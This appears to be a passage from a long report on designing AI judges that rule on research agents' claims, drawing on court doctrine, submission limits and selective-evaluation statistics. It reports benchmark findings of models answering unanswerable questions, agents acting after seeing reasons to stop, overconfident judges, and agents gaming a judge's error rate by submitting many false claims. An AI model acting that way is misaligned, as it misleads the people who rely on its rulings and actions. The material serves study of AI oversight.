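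The separation of powers has no direct counterpart for AI judges. An AI judge has no elected legislature to leave questions to, and its operator can allow advisory opinions if they are useful. If a research agent asks the judge to rule that the laboratory's spending policy is foolish, the judge should decline, no matter who asks, because the policy is outside the judge's written scope.

A stronger reason to limit who may ask for a ruling is the autonomy of the people affected. Suppose a second research agent submits the first agent's method for a ruling after only one training run. If the judge rejects the method and the rejection stays on the record, the first agent's team bears the consequences of a request it did not make. For rulings with lasting effects, the operator could accept requests only from the team responsible for the claim or from whoever has to act on the ruling.

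But an injury requirement would be a mistake where the purpose is to find faults. A stranger who discovers a security flaw in a program often hasn't been harmed by it, but the developers still want to know. The same is true of an outside auditor who notices that an AI judge approves too many false claims. The English approach suits these cases better because it can let a well-informed outsider bring a complaint when nobody else is likely to.

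Control of the caseload carries over best to AI judges, for two reasons. First, people usually have to act on an AI judge's decisions, and their time is limited. A judge might rule on a thousand claims overnight, but the engineers who rerun the successful experiments cannot keep up. Second, repeated requests give an agent more chances to benefit from the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 9% of false claims and its errors are independent. An agent that submits two false claims has a 17% chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent that submits ten has a 61% chance.

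### What happens when filing becomes cheap

Courts have relied, intentionally or not, on the cost of suing to keep cases out. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year. Lawyers' fees explain part of this, but many people also never realise that their misfortune might be a legal wrong. Arbel told a chatbot that his landlord wanted him to pay for removing mould from the basement. It gave a fairly generic reply that this was typically the landlord's responsibility. Such a reply is enough to alert a tenant that he may have a claim, and the chatbot can then help draft it.

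He expects a boom in litigation, with both good cases and bad. The cost of suing currently deters companies that buy old consumer debts from pursuing sums below $500, and often below $1,000. If AI lowers that cost, some of the new lawsuits will be against the poor people cheaper justice was supposed to help.

Arbel compares courts and legislatures to a thermostat because they are likely to respond to a rise in filings by adjusting the rules until the number falls. They can raise fees, which already exceed $400 for a civil case in federal court. They can also require more detailed complaints, as the Supreme Court did in 2007 and 2009, though research that Arbel cites found little effect on filing except among people without lawyers. Congress responded to a surge of prisoners' lawsuits in the 1990s by requiring prisoners to complete the prison's own complaints process before suing. Each adjustment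 also excludes some good claims, so people who can finally afford to sue may have fewer rights to enforce.

AI also weakens some of these controls. A detailed complaint used to take skill and money to write, so people with hopeless cases often didn't file one. A language model can write one in minutes and may invent plausible facts to fill the gaps. An AI judge therefore gains little by asking a research agent to explain in writing why it needs a ruling, because the agent can write a convincing explanation whether or not it needs one. A budget code or the name of a responsible employee is harder to invent if the operator checks it.

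Arbel would prefer courts to use AI to process more cases. He says readers should consider his central claim disproven if AI has had no noticeable effect on litigation within five to eight years.

### Limits by person, by fee and by content

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already tightened its submission rules in response to AI. It received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. For 2027 it allows each author at most five, publishes the submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The committee adopted these rules because, according to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. The cap doesn't limit growth from many people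 submitting one or two papers each, though the total might have been higher without it.

For 2027, the machine-learning conference ICLR allows each author to submit up to 20 papers, but limits "new authors", who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field, to one. This limits the occasional submitters whom STOC's cap misses. It also prevents a newcomer from submitting a second good paper, while an established author can submit twenty weak ones.

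Any limit that applies by person requires knowing who is asking. Software agents make this harder because an operator can run fifty copies of a research agent under fifty names. The laboratory would have to count each agent's requests as coming from the team or employee responsible for it.

Fees work without establishing who is asking, since fifty copies of the same petitioner would pay fifty fees. But a fee high enough to make a large company hesitate would exclude most individuals. Fees also change what people submit. The European Patent Office began charging more for excess claims in 2008, and applicants responded by filing fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection.

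The curl project, which maintains a widely used free program for transferring data, had been receiving AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first required reporters to disclose their use of AI and threatened to ban those who sent junk, then stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. This removed a reason to send in guesses and, unlike a fee, did not charge anyone for reporting a real flaw. But the project may lose researchers who need the income. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have lost more, because researchers using AI tools had also found dozens of genuine bugs in curl.

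The remaining option is to limit submissions by content. In 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. The rule saves arXiv's moderators from judging these papers, but only because a journal or conference has to judge them first. It excludes even a position paper with a good original argument if the paper has not yet passed peer review. The moderators could accept such a paper if they judged each one themselves, but that would take the time the rule was meant to save.

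### Slowing filings without judging them

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes a way to limit submissions without assessing their content. It is meant to protect human reviewers in places such as patent offices, journals and courts, where anyone may submit, mistakes do serious harm and no mechanical check can settle whether a submission is right. An institution can review properly only if the total time needed to review submissions stays within the time its reviewers have. If that total grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. More accurate AI might not help either. If AI triples applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

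The proposal begins with features a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. It divides each count by the field's median, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results, with weights the institution can adjust. With equal weights, an application with twice the median in all three features scores 8. One with ten times the median number of pages and very few claims or references scores 10, because low counts do not offset high ones. Ordinary applications join the queue directly, up to an allowance for each person, and reviewers work through the queue for a fixed number of hours.

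A submission that exceeds the threshold or the allowance needs something extra to get in. In Naito's example, the submitter shows identification at an office, waits there, and receives a code that admits that one submission. With a base time of two hours, a submission scoring eight times the threshold would require a sixteen-hour wait. Naito prefers time to money because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have each day. But a rich company can still hire people to wait, and the burden is heaviest for people who are disabled or live far away. Waiting also would not deter a valuable filing. If a submission is worth $10,000, an hour of waiting costs $30, and the score is twice the threshold, the base time would have to be more than 166 hours to deter it. Naito offers waiting only as proof that such a mechanism is possible and does not recommend adopting it as it stands.

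In a simulation, the full scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. The simulation's inputs were assumptions, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years. Naito accepts that they might need only one or two years, since a language model can easily compress a patent application to fit a page limit. The allowance per person was more robust. In fast-growing fields, it did better than extra supervision in about 80% of runs, as long as running it took no resources from reviewing. In 2026, arXiv adopted this kind of limit, allowing two submissions a month.

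The case for limiting requests to an AI judge depends on whether people must check its rulings. If a program can check every result, as a proof checker can for formal mathematics, the operator may only need more computers to handle more requests. If a laboratory's engineers must confirm each approval, the limit should reflect how many they can confirm, even if the AI judge could rule on far more.

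A journal can limit how often an author submits, but Naito acknowledges that a similar limit on litigants would be much harder to justify, because access to a court is a right. Courts do restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless lawsuits, sometimes by requiring them to get a judge's permission before filing another without a lawyer. The judge then has to consider whether the new case has any merit, which takes some of the time the restriction was meant to save.

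## A decidable question: checking the claim before judging it

A party with standing can still bring a question that a court cannot usefully answer. The complaint may fail to state a claim because the law does not forbid the conduct it describes, or the dispute may not be ripe because it depends on events that have not happened yet.

### Assuming that the facts are true

To decide whether a complaint states a claim, the judge takes the facts it alleges as true. In the baker's case, the judge would ask only whether the buyer of an oven that never reaches the promised temperature has a right to damages. For fifty years after *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), a judge could dismiss only if it was beyond doubt that no provable set of facts would entitle the plaintiff to relief. A vague complaint usually survived, and the plaintiff could look for the details in discovery, the pre-trial exchange of documents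 and testimony.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete in each other's territories. Their main evidence was that the companies had all behaved the same way. Jones Day's *Pleading Facts and Arguing Plausibility* explains that the Supreme Court found this at least as consistent with lawful business as with a conspiracy, since each company might have had its own reasons to stay in its territory. The Court was also concerned that defendants settle weak cases to avoid the high cost of discovery. It therefore required a complaint to make the claim plausible and not merely conceivable.

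In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court applied this standard to all federal civil cases and divided it into two steps. The judge sets aside any statement that is only a conclusion, then uses "judicial experience and common sense" to decide whether the remaining facts plausibly support the claim. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man the government detained after the September 11 attacks, had called Attorney General John Ashcroft the "principal architect" of a discriminatory detention policy. The Court set this aside as a conclusion. Iqbal had also alleged that the FBI arrested thousands of Arab Muslim men, but the Court thought the search for the attackers' associates was a more likely explanation than discrimination.

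Many scholars objected that judges could now dismiss a case because of an innocent explanation that appeared nowhere in the complaint. The Supreme Court has since been more lenient. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) reviews opinions, briefs and oral arguments from the Court's cases after *Iqbal* and counts only two in which the Court found a complaint's facts insufficient. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association claimed that a New York regulator had pressured companies to stop doing business with it. An appeals court preferred an innocent explanation of her conduct, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed because judges must read the complaint as a whole and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour.

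### What happened to dismissal rates

In *The Twiqbal Puzzle and Empirical Study of Civil Procedure*, Engstrom (2013) counted about twenty studies of the effects of *Twombly* and *Iqbal*. According to *A Closer Look at New Pleading in the Litigation Marketplace*, the studies consistently found single-digit increases in the dismissal rate after *Iqbal*, though not all were statistically significant. Researchers disagree about what those increases mean.

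The best-known work comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011) compared orders from 23 district courts in the first halves of 2006 and 2010. The researchers took the orders from court records because commercial databases seem to over-represent successful motions, and they left out cases involving prisoners or people without lawyers. Judges granted at least part of the motion in 66% of the orders in 2006 and 75% in 2010. The whole increase came from orders that let the plaintiff amend the complaint, which rose from 21% to 35% of all orders. Orders that granted the motion without that chance fell from 45% to 40%.

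The mix of cases had also changed. Lawsuits over mortgages and other loans had tripled after the housing crash. Most of these lawsuits faced no early motion to dismiss, but when judges ruled on one in 2010, they granted at least part of it 92% of the time, often for reasons unrelated to plausibility, such as missed time limits. Once Cecil and colleagues adjusted for the court, the type of case and earlier amendments, only the loan cases showed a significant increase. In a follow-up, *Update on Resolution of Rule 12(b)(6) Motions Granted with Leave to Amend* (2011), they found that plaintiffs amended their complaints in 64% of the cases where they could. Defendants ultimately prevailed in 56% of cases in 2006 and 63% in 2010. Without the loan cases, the difference was 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

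Hoffman, in *Twombly and Iqbal’s Measure*, drew a less reassuring conclusion from the same research, which also found that a plaintiff was twice as likely to face a motion after *Iqbal*. That adjusted estimate, a rise from 2.9% to 5.8%, covers personal injury and similar cases. The unadjusted rate for all cases rose less, from 4.0% to 6.2%, but even that increase produces more dismissals if the success rate stays the same. If defendants win two thirds of their motions, they win about 27 when they file 40 per thousand cases and about 41 when they file 62.

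The success rate can also stay the same when judges become stricter, because defendants who expect a stricter judge may attack stronger complaints that they would once have left alone. Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery?*, allowed for such changes and estimated that the two decisions had hurt plaintiffs in at least 15% to 21% of the cases that faced a motion. Hubbard, in *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal*, points out that this minimum is only about 1% of all cases, because few cases face a motion. Both figures can be right, but they give very different impressions of the decisions.

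An average can also hide a large effect on one group. Public Citizen's *Study shows Supreme Court’s 2009 decision on pleading standards has significant impact* reports research by the law professor Alex Reinert, who found that the dismissal rate rose from 42% to 59% for individuals with lawyers, but only from 37% to 38% for corporate plaintiffs.

These rates don't show whether the additional dismissals were correct. Engstrom describes a test Gelbach devised for this. If judges can identify weak cases from the complaint alone, the surviving cases should be stronger, and defendants should win summary judgment less often. In Gelbach's preliminary data on job discrimination and contract cases, defendants won it as often as before. Reinert also found no improvement in the quality of surviving cases. The evidence is indirect, since defendants may also have changed when they ask for summary judgment.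 Still, if experienced judges struggle to identify weak cases by asking whether a complaint sounds plausible, an operator should hesitate to have an AI judge reject claims on that basis before it has seen any evidence.

### Ripeness

Federal courts generally decide whether a dispute is ripe by asking whether the issue is fit for a decision now and how much hardship a delay would cause. The Supreme Court considered both questions in two 1967 cases about the Food and Drug Administration. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, drug companies challenged a rule that made them print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label. The agency had not yet prosecuted anyone, but the Court found the dispute ripe because the legal question did not depend on further facts and the companies had to choose between expensive new labels and the risk of penalties.

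In *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, cosmetics makers challenged a rule that let the Food and Drug Administration suspend certain services to a company that refused entry to its inspectors. The Court declined to rule because nobody yet knew whether or why the agency would order an inspection, and a company that refused one could wait to challenge a suspension without much harm in the meantime. A plaintiff whose case is not ripe can usually sue again once the facts have developed.

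### Five defects in a question

The research agent claims that its new training method improves accuracy, based on one score of 74% compared with one of 71%. An AI judge could check this claim for five defects before ruling on it.

| Defect | How it might appear in the agent's claim | What the judge should return |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | "Accuracy" could mean the share of all images labelled correctly or an average over categories, and "improves" could mean by any amount | The possible meanings, with a request to choose one |
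| Missing information | The agent does not name the test set, the training time or the number of runs | A list of the missing items |
| False premise | The agent states that neither model trained on the test images, but one did | The false statement and the evidence against it |
| No correct option | The judge must attribute the gain to either the new method or longer training, but it came from chance | "None of these" |
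| Outcome not yet known | The agent predicts a gain on a model that nobody has trained | The event that would make the claim ready |

A judge needs to distinguish missing information from an outcome that is not yet known, because the agent can supply a training log it forgot to attach but not the result of an unfinished run. If the run finishes on Friday, the judge can usually wait. But if the laboratory's computer reservation ends on Thursday, waiting causes hardship, and a ruling marked as provisional may be worth having.

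The two steps from *Iqbal* help to find the gaps. If the agent describes its result as "a robust and significant improvement", the judge sets that aside as a conclusion and is left with two scores from one run each. Even if both scores are correct, they don't show that the method improves accuracy, because longer training or a lucky random starting point could also have produced the three extra points. The Court saw the same weakness in *Twombly*, and the judge can find it here without opening a log.

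The AI judge should then ask for the training times and more runs instead of dismissing the claim. Strict pleading is hardest on plaintiffs who need facts that only the defendant has, such as an employer's reasons for firing someone. The research agent has its own logs, so it can easily provide the details. An outside auditor who suspects a developer of training on test images would deserve more leniency, because the developer holds the data.

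After these repairs, the claim might read:

> Image classifiers trained with the new method correctly label a share of the laboratory's 10,000 reserved test images that is at least one percentage point higher than the share for classifiers of the same design trained in the standard way. Each share is an average over three runs. Both groups train for the same number of steps on the same images, none of which are test images.

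The permitted verdicts would be "supported", "refuted" and "the logs do not settle it". The judge could draft the new wording, but the agent should confirm it, because otherwise the judge may rule on a claim nobody made.

### Do models notice unanswerable questions?

These checks depend on the AI judge noticing the defect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively, along with others that they should. One user, for example, asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The researchers took 17 of their 20 datasets from earlier work and made the other three by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

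They sorted the questions into six types:

- questions with no known answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training, for which its information may be out of date
- questions whose answer depends on personal opinion
- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail
- questions that leave the user's intention unclear.

The main measure was abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Pointing out the problem or asking for clarification counted as abstaining. Recall was close to perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on a set of medical questions. When the models abstained, they were generally right to, so their main fault was answering too often.

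Increasing the size of Meta's Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on maths and science, where reasoning training helps most. When they let one of these models reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, or invented the missing detail. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers teaches a model to always give an answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many more unnecessary abstentions,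 so it is an inexpensive first step for an operator.

These results are from 2025, and the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. The finding about reasoning rests mainly on two open models, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. A small Llama model classified responses as abstentions or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

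### Acting when the instructions are defective

More recently, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents that use software tools, on a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change gives it a reason not to. For example, one instruction tells the agent to find and save the boarding pass for booking STN-48291. The paired instruction leaves out the booking code, and the inbox contains several boarding passes.

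The other changes cover seven more situations. An instruction may contradict itself, use a verb with two meanings such as "finalize", or add a drastic step such as deleting a whole folder. A tool the agent needs may be missing or broken. The agent may also find records that conflict, or a notice that forbids sharing them.

An agent passes a pair of tasks only if it acts in the one where it should and declines or asks for clarification in the other. Agents that always act or always refuse score zero, and random choices score at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks in which they should act and 59% of those in which they should not. They did worst when evidence conflicted, passing 28% of pairs, and best when a tool was missing, passing 67%.

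Being good at a task did not make a model better at recognising when to decline it. Progress since 2025 has been uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at declining, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will improve the check.

Agents often failed to stop even after noticing the problem. When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent that reason. This resembles Xu's finding that AI judges ruled on claims even when they could recognise that the evidence conflicted. Some agents also acted too early, cancelling a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. An AI judge whose ruling releases money should finish checking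 the question before the ruling takes effect.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify whether each agent had declined, based on its final message. For tasks that change something, a program also checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 responses, and GPT-5.4's labels differed from their majority on four, each time marking a response as an abstention when the majority did not. Three outside annotators then labelled 80 more, and GPT-5.4's labels differed from their majority on two. Its prompt included the type of task and whether the agent was supposed to decline, which could have biased it towards the expected label. The close match with independent human labels suggests that any such bias was small.

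Neither benchmark tests AI judges, but an operator could borrow the paired design. One version of an item would contain the repaired claim and complete logs, and the other would be the same but without the training times. The judge would pass only if it ruled on the complete version and asked for the training times in the other. This tests for both false dismissals and false admissions, so a judge cannot pass just by being cautious.

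### Defects that only the merits reveal

Testing a claim by assuming its facts are true takes one extra reading and no experiments. Suppose an engineer's rerun costs $2,000, and 30 of every 100 claims would prove nothing even if every statement in them were accurate. Returning those 30 for repair postpones $60,000 of reruns, and avoids the rerun for any claim the agent cannot repair.

The test cannot detect a false premise, because it assumes the premise is true. If the agent states that its model never saw the test images, the repaired claim passes, even if the statement is wrong and the model may have memorised the answers. To find out, the judge would have to compare the training and test images. Courts accept this limit and leave false allegations to discovery and trial.

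Some false statements are easier to find because the claimant's own documents contradict them. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* mentions plaintiffs who damaged their case by attaching a document that undercut their allegations. An AI judge can make the same comparison. If the agent claims equal training times but its logs show 40,000 steps for the new method and 20,000 for the standard one, the judge can see the contradiction without knowing anything about image classifiers.

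Detecting other defects takes the same knowledge as judging the merits. In Demir's test, a model could recognise that none of the holdings fitted only if it understood what the missing holding should have been. A judge that knows too little to answer a question may also know too little to see that the question is faulty. (Being unsure of the answer to a sound question is a separate reason to decline.) The operator should therefore check for undefined terms and missing information at the start, but still allow the judge to return "false premise" or "none of these" after examining the evidence.

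## Confidence: when an AI judge should decline to rule

A claim can be answerable and within an AI judge's written scope but still be too hard for that judge. The logs might be complete but noisy, or the answer might depend on a fact that the model never learned. An AI judge that recognised such claims could decline to rule on them and leave them to a stronger model or an engineer. Researchers call this selective evaluation.

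### Coverage and selective risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses two numbers to describe a system that can decline to rule. Coverage is the share of items on which the system rules, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. Requiring more confidence before each ruling normally reduces both.

Suppose the laboratory's engineers have now settled 400 claims about image classifiers, and the AI judge is still right on 91% of them, so it makes 36 errors. It gives each verdict a confidence score between 0 and 1. If it ruled only when the score was at least 0.9, it would rule on 300 claims and get nine wrong. Its coverage would be 75% and its selective risk 3%. The other 27 errors are among the 100 claims it would decline, so the score is a good guide to which claims are hard. With a useless score, the risk would stay near 9% at any cut-off.

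### Chow's rule

The best cut-off depends on how bad a wrong verdict is compared with declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) attributes the standard rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for a wrong verdict, and *c* for declining. If the judge has probability *p* of being right, ruling has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. Ruling is therefore at least as good as declining when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the judge should rule only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

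When the judge declines to rule, the laboratory pays an engineer $2,000 to rerun the experiment. If a wrong approval wastes $20,000, *c* is 2,000 divided by 20,000, or 0.1, and the judge should approve a method only when it is at least 90% likely to work. If wrongly rejecting a sound method loses the laboratory only $5,000, *c* is 0.4 for rejections, and the judge can reject a method that is at least 60% likely to fail. Methods with a 40% to 90% chance of working go to the engineer.

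The rule only requires the judge's estimate to be on the correct side of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But language models are often too confident, which can put their estimates on the wrong side. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested GPT-4 on picking the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. Its confidence differed from its rate of agreement by 22 percentage points on average, mostly because its confidence was too high. If an operator told that model to rule only when it was 90% confident, far more than one in ten of its rulings would be wrong.

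### Setting a cut-off from settled cases

The operator can instead choose the cut-off from calibration items, which are cases with known answers that played no part in building the judge.

1. Choose a target error rate, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance of certifying a judge that misses it, also 5% here.
2. Run the judge on the calibration items and record each verdict and confidence score.
3. For a proposed cut-off, count the rulings it would accept and the errors among them.
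4. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have at least a 5% chance of occurring.
5. Adopt the cut-off only if the bound is no higher than the target.

In the laboratory's example, the judge made nine errors in 300 accepted claims, or 3%. That looks comfortably below the 5% target, but the judge may have been lucky. If its true error rate were exactly 5%, the laboratory would expect 15 errors, and the chance of seeing nine or fewer would be

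P(X ≤ 9) = Σ C(300, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(300 − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to 9, which is 0.065.

A 6.5% chance is too high to rule out luck at the 5% level. Raising the assumed error rate until the chance falls to 5% gives the upper bound, 5.18%, so the cut-off fails. With eight errors, the bound would have been 4.76% and the cut-off would have passed.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) calls a target "sample-limited" when the observed rate meets it but the bound does not. More calibration items can solve this. Twelve errors in 400 accepted claims is also 3%, but the bound drops to about 4.8%. If the observed rate exceeds the target, the target looks "model-limited", and the operator probably needs a stricter cut-off or a better judge. Even a judge that makes no errors needs at least 59 accepted items to certify a 5% target, because a judge with a true error rate of 5% would get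 58 in a row right slightly more than 5% of the time.

The more cut-offs an operator tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of wrongly passing a cut-off by the number of cut-offs tried. With ten cut-offs, each must pass at 0.5% instead of 5%, so one that accepts 300 claims can have at most five errors instead of eight.

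*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a less demanding alternative, fixed-sequence testing. The operator decides the order of the cut-offs in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, so the chance of certifying any bad cut-off is at most 5%. The operator should start with a cut-off that accepts at least 59 items, because one that accepts fewer would fail and end the testing.

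A certified error rate is only an average. Suppose the judge has a 1% error rate on 250 of the accepted claims and 20% on the other 50, which are harder. The expected total is 12.5 errors, or 4.2%, which is below the target. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.1 would send all 50 harder claims to the engineer. If a single wrong approval could have serious consequences, the laboratory should check the error rate near the cut-off as well as the average.

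### Starting with the cheapest judge

Jung and colleagues applied these methods to AI judges with Cascaded Selective Evaluation. A cheap model judges each pair of answers first. If its confidence is below its cut-off, the pair goes to a stronger model with its own cut-off. If the strongest model is not confident enough either, the system abstains. The guarantee is for agreement with the majority of human annotators.

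One way to get better confidence scores is to prompt each model up to five times, each time with different example preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. If these "simulated annotators" disagree, the confidence is low. This method cut GPT-4's average gap between confidence and agreement from 22 percentage points to about 10.

Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and accepted a 10% chance of missing it. They repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data, each with 500 calibration items.

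| How the system decides when to rule | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rules on every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 rules when its stated confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 uses the loosest cut-off whose observed error rate meets the target | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three-model cascade with an upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Without the upper bound, a cut-off that met the target on the calibration items missed it on new items nearly half the time (third row).

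Although GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's rulings, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With a single prompt per model, the cascade cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4 alone and coverage was still 60.9%, so the extra prompts were poor value here. The models are old now, but the calibration procedure does not depend on the choice of models.

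The system tended to decline pairs on which people also disagreed. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the declined pairs, compared with 90% on the accepted ones. Declining such pairs is reasonable for matters of taste, but for factual claims, agreement with people is a weaker standard than the truth. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) avoids this problem by testing a judge's predictions against the winners of A/B tests, randomised experiments that compare two versions of a product. The laboratory's reruns provide a similar standard.

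### Looking for evidence before giving up

A judge that abstains whenever it is uncertain leaves some cases undecided that it could decide with a little more information. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search before the judge abstains. The judge reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Its uncertainty score is lowest when it gives nearly all its probability to "true" or "false", and highest when it divides the probability equally between them. If the score is below a cut-off, the judge rules from its own knowledge. Otherwise, it reads the top three search results and judges again. If the new score is below a second cut-off, it rules. Otherwise, it abstains and flags the item for a person.

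The researchers used 2,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks. Two models answered the questions, and four fairly small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, assessed the answers. The researchers repeatedly chose the cut-offs on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, judging its own answers with a target error rate of 20%.

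| Benchmark | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Observed error rate with search | Coverage with search after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

The average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and benchmark. But 20% is a lenient target. With a 5% target, this judge ruled on 12% of TriviaQA questions and almost none of the questions in the other benchmarks.

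The last column matters because the main results do not correct for the search over cut-offs. With 1,000 calibration items, an operator may have up to a million pairs of cut-offs to try. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that only the corrected version has the full guarantee. They argue that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring cut-offs accept nearly the same items, and that the coverage an operator could certify is much closer to the uncorrected figure. This is plausible, but the observed error rates do not show that it is right, because they are averages over 100 random divisions of the data, and an average of 18% can include divisions above 20%. An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the cut-offs on one half of the calibration items and certifying that single choice on the other half.

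It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the search results. On HotpotQA, much of it may have come from the different prompt. Asking the judge to reconsider its verdict without new evidence raised coverage only from 5% to 7%, but using the search prompt with no results in it raised coverage to 57%, compared with 74% for the full system. Real search results did not always help, and they made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of the questions.

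The known answers also had a weakness, because another small language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. The certified error rates therefore measure agreement with that model and are only as reliable as its labels. When the researchers required an exact textual match instead, a 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on NQ-Open fell from 56% to zero at a 15% error target, because the stricter test marked many correct verdicts as errors.

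### Choosing among many candidates

Confidence is harder to interpret when a judge must pick one of ten candidates. The judge spreads its probability over all of them, so a low probability for its top choice may mean only that there were many alternatives. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that higher confidence became a less reliable sign of agreement with people as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 20.

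The judge decides in two stages. It first ranks the candidates and keeps a shortlist, whose length is based on the calibration items. If the human favourite was among the judge's top three in about 90% of those items, the shortlist has three places. The judge then measures how far its top choice leads the runner-up. It picks the top choice if the lead exceeds a cut-off set with the same kind of upper bound as before, and otherwise abstains. If the shortlist contains the favourite 90% of the time and the final choice is right in 90% of those cases, the system should agree with people at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time when it rules.

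With ten candidates, the strongest judge, a 120-billion-parameter model, agreed with people on only 54% to 60% of items when it had to rule on all of them. The two-stage method covered 64% to 72% of items and met the 81% agreement target in 95% to 97% of runs. A one-stage version with the same confidence score covered 50% to 58% of items and met the target in 72% to 79% of runs, below the 90% the method is supposed to reach. On a summarisation benchmark, a cascade of three models raised two-stage coverage from 70% to 81%.

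Li and colleagues attribute the one-stage failures to unreliable confidence scores. That explanation seems incomplete. According to *Learn then Test*, fixed-sequence testing is valid whatever the order of the tests, so poor scores should reduce coverage without letting extra errors through. Something else may have gone wrong in the one-stage calibration, so the size of the two-stage advantage is uncertain.

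The 81% guarantee also depends on the assumption that the shortlist is no more likely to miss the favourite when the judge is confident. The researchers' data support this, but an operator would have to check it for each new use. The method also assumes that every item has exactly one best candidate, so it offers no protection when all ten candidates are wrong.

### Do judges decline the right cases?

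All these methods impose a cut-off from outside. Many AI judges hardly ever decline when the decision is left to them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine AI models graded answers that five language models had written to 3,800 medical questions. Graders could mark each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

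The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine AI models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers. The two best, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 gradings each. On the 200 questions that all the physicians graded, Gemini 3 Flash matched their majority 87.8% of the time, nearly as often as a typical physician matched the other nine (88.3%). But it did not abstain on any of the roughly one in eight answers where it differed from the majority.

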